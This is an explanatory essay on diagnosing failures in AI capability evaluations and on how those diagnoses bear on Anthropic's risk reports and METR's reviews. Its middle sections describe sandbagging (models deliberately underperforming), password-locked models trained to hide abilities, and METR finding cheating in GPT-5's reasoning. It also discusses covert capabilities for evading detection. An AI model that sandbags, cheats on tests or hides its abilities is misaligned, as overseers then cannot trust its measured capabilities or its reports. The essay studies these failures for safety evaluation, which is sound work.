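Chance can have the same effect. Suppose each task requires an agent to find a file on one of three identical servers, and the test allows only one guess. The best possible success rate is 33%, but a real attacker could search all three servers. A low score is accurate under the test's rules, but it is a poor measure of the harm the model could do outside the test.

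The opposite mistake is to blame bad luck or a faulty task when the model has a real weakness. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, and the evaluator dismisses the other 40 as unfair and stops trying to improve the result. If only 10 are impossible, and a better debugging tool would let the model pass 20 of the remaining 30, its score could have been 80. The developer also loses the chance to learn why the model fails without the tool.

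It isn't always obvious which explanation is right. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was tested on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved, but it occasionally misinterpreted subtle instructions, which METR regarded as a failing of the model. If skilled people reliably understood the same instructions, that would confirm METR's view, but if they disagreed about the meaning, the instructions might be ambiguous.

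### What better elicitation can show

Each cause of failure predicts a different response to better elicitation.

| Why the model fails | Effect of better prompts, better tools or more computing time | What else would raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| The test setup does not draw out an ability that the model has | Score rises | Further training on good examples |
| The model lacks the ability | Little or no change | A more capable model |
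| The input lacks necessary facts | No change, unless a tool can find the facts | Adding the facts |
| The task or its grader is faulty | No change, unless the model guesses or already knows what the grader wants | Repairing the task |

If the model is not cheating, a rising score proves that some of the earlier failures were avoidable. A flat score is compatible with the last three rows, and also with the first if the evaluator has tried the wrong kind of help. In Liu and Liu's experiment with financial filings, a structured summary helped where longer reasoning did not, and in Koplow and colleagues' circuit task the models needed to run code. Sometimes a higher limit on output length is enough, as it was for the two DeepSeek models that had failed some mathematics questions.

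The score can also seem to level off before it does. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 30 are impossible, 50 have a 60% chance of success on each attempt and 20 have a 2% chance. A program detects any successful attempt, as it could when the task is to break into a computer.

| Attempts per task | Expected number of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30 |
| 5 | 51 |
| 10 | 54 |
| 100 | 67 |
| Unlimited | 70 |

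Doubling the budget from five attempts to ten adds only about two solved tasks, although 100 attempts would add nearly 14 more. An evaluator might reasonably stop at ten, where the total appears to level off near 54 because the budget is too small for the difficult tasks. The real plateau is at 70, because the remaining tasks are impossible, but the evaluator can't tell these two causes apart from the totals alone.

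How much a flat result means depends on how likely the score was to rise if the model had the ability. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can do a dangerous task. If the elicitation would reveal the ability 80% of the time when it exists, failure to find it lowers the probability to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 4.8%.

If the elicitation would reveal the ability only 30% of the time, a flat result lowers the probability only from 20% to 15%. If the task is impossible to pass, a flat result is no evidence about the ability, and the probability should stay at 20%. If the evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that the task is impossible, the 80% detection rate drops to 56%, and a flat result lowers the probability to about 10%.

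Researchers can estimate the detection rate by testing their methods on models whose hidden ability they already know. For example, they can train a model to fail certain tasks unless the prompt contains a password. The score with the password shows what the model can do. A second team, which doesn't know the password, then tries to draw out the ability with prompts, tools or further training. If this team usually recovers the known score, then a failure to raise an ordinary model's score is more convincing evidence that the model can't do better. Passing a task with the password also shows that the task is possible.

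These tests are imperfect because an ability that researchers hid on purpose may be easier or harder to recover than one an ordinary model fails to use. The second team may also try harder when it knows there is something to find.

Models might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Repeating the test might not reveal the hidden ability, because the model could score low every time. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and also uncovered many cases of cheating. Such a review depends on the written reasoning being a reasonable guide to why the model acted as it did. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR further confidence that the measured abilities weren't misleading.

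### Safety claims that rest on inability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, is unlikely. Its first claim is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to cause harm without detection. Its other claims concern the models' alignment and the monitoring and security that might stop them. Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong. Covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes or increase suddenly in larger models, and models might recognise tests more often than it thinks.

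METR reviewed this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It considered Anthropic's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

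Diagnosing test failures correctly matters a great deal when a safety judgement has this basis. As an invented example, suppose a model tries to do something catastrophic, and safeguards would stop half of the attempts that it is able to carry out. If there is a 5% chance that the model has the ability, the attempt has a 2.5% chance of success. If evaluators mistook faulty tasks or weak elicitation for inability, and the chance that the model has the ability is really 20%, the attempt has a 10% chance of success. If the safeguards stopped 99% of such attempts, the same mistake would raise the chance of success only from 0.05% to 0.2%. Better safeguards therefore make a safety case less sensitive to errors in capability tests.

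The October review was fairly brief and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues therefore could not use it to run new elicitation experiments or check for themselves whether the tasks behind Anthropic's capability claims were sound. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

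A judgement that relies on what a model can't do also goes out of date. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already given limited capabilities as part of the reason for considering Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 low-risk. Liu and colleagues estimate that the task length leading models can handle doubles about every six months. At that rate, it would have quadrupled between the two reviews.

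By June 2026, METR had concluded that its 38 hard tasks did not establish the most that Claude Mythos 5 could do, and that it would need to develop harder ones. It still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks at a leading AI company. METR based this judgement on several kinds of evidence, including the model's poor choices on an open-ended research task, and said that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

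For the next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, along with earlier models' results. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. Using many benchmarks reduces the influence of any one faulty test, but if many of the benchmarks contain impossible tasks, their scores will all level off below 100% and make the model look as though it has reached its limit.

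METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much better access to Anthropic's private data and focused on the risk that models would automate AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even with extensive access, its reviewers could not say with confidence that the models were below the threshold. The two reviews are compatible, since a model can be useful for research without being able to cause a catastrophe undetected.

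Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. As models succeed at more of the solvable tasks, impossible ones make up a growing share of their failures. In the example with 30% impossible tasks, they account for 59% of failures when a model solves 70% of the solvable tasks, 81% when it solves 90%, and 98% when it solves 99%.
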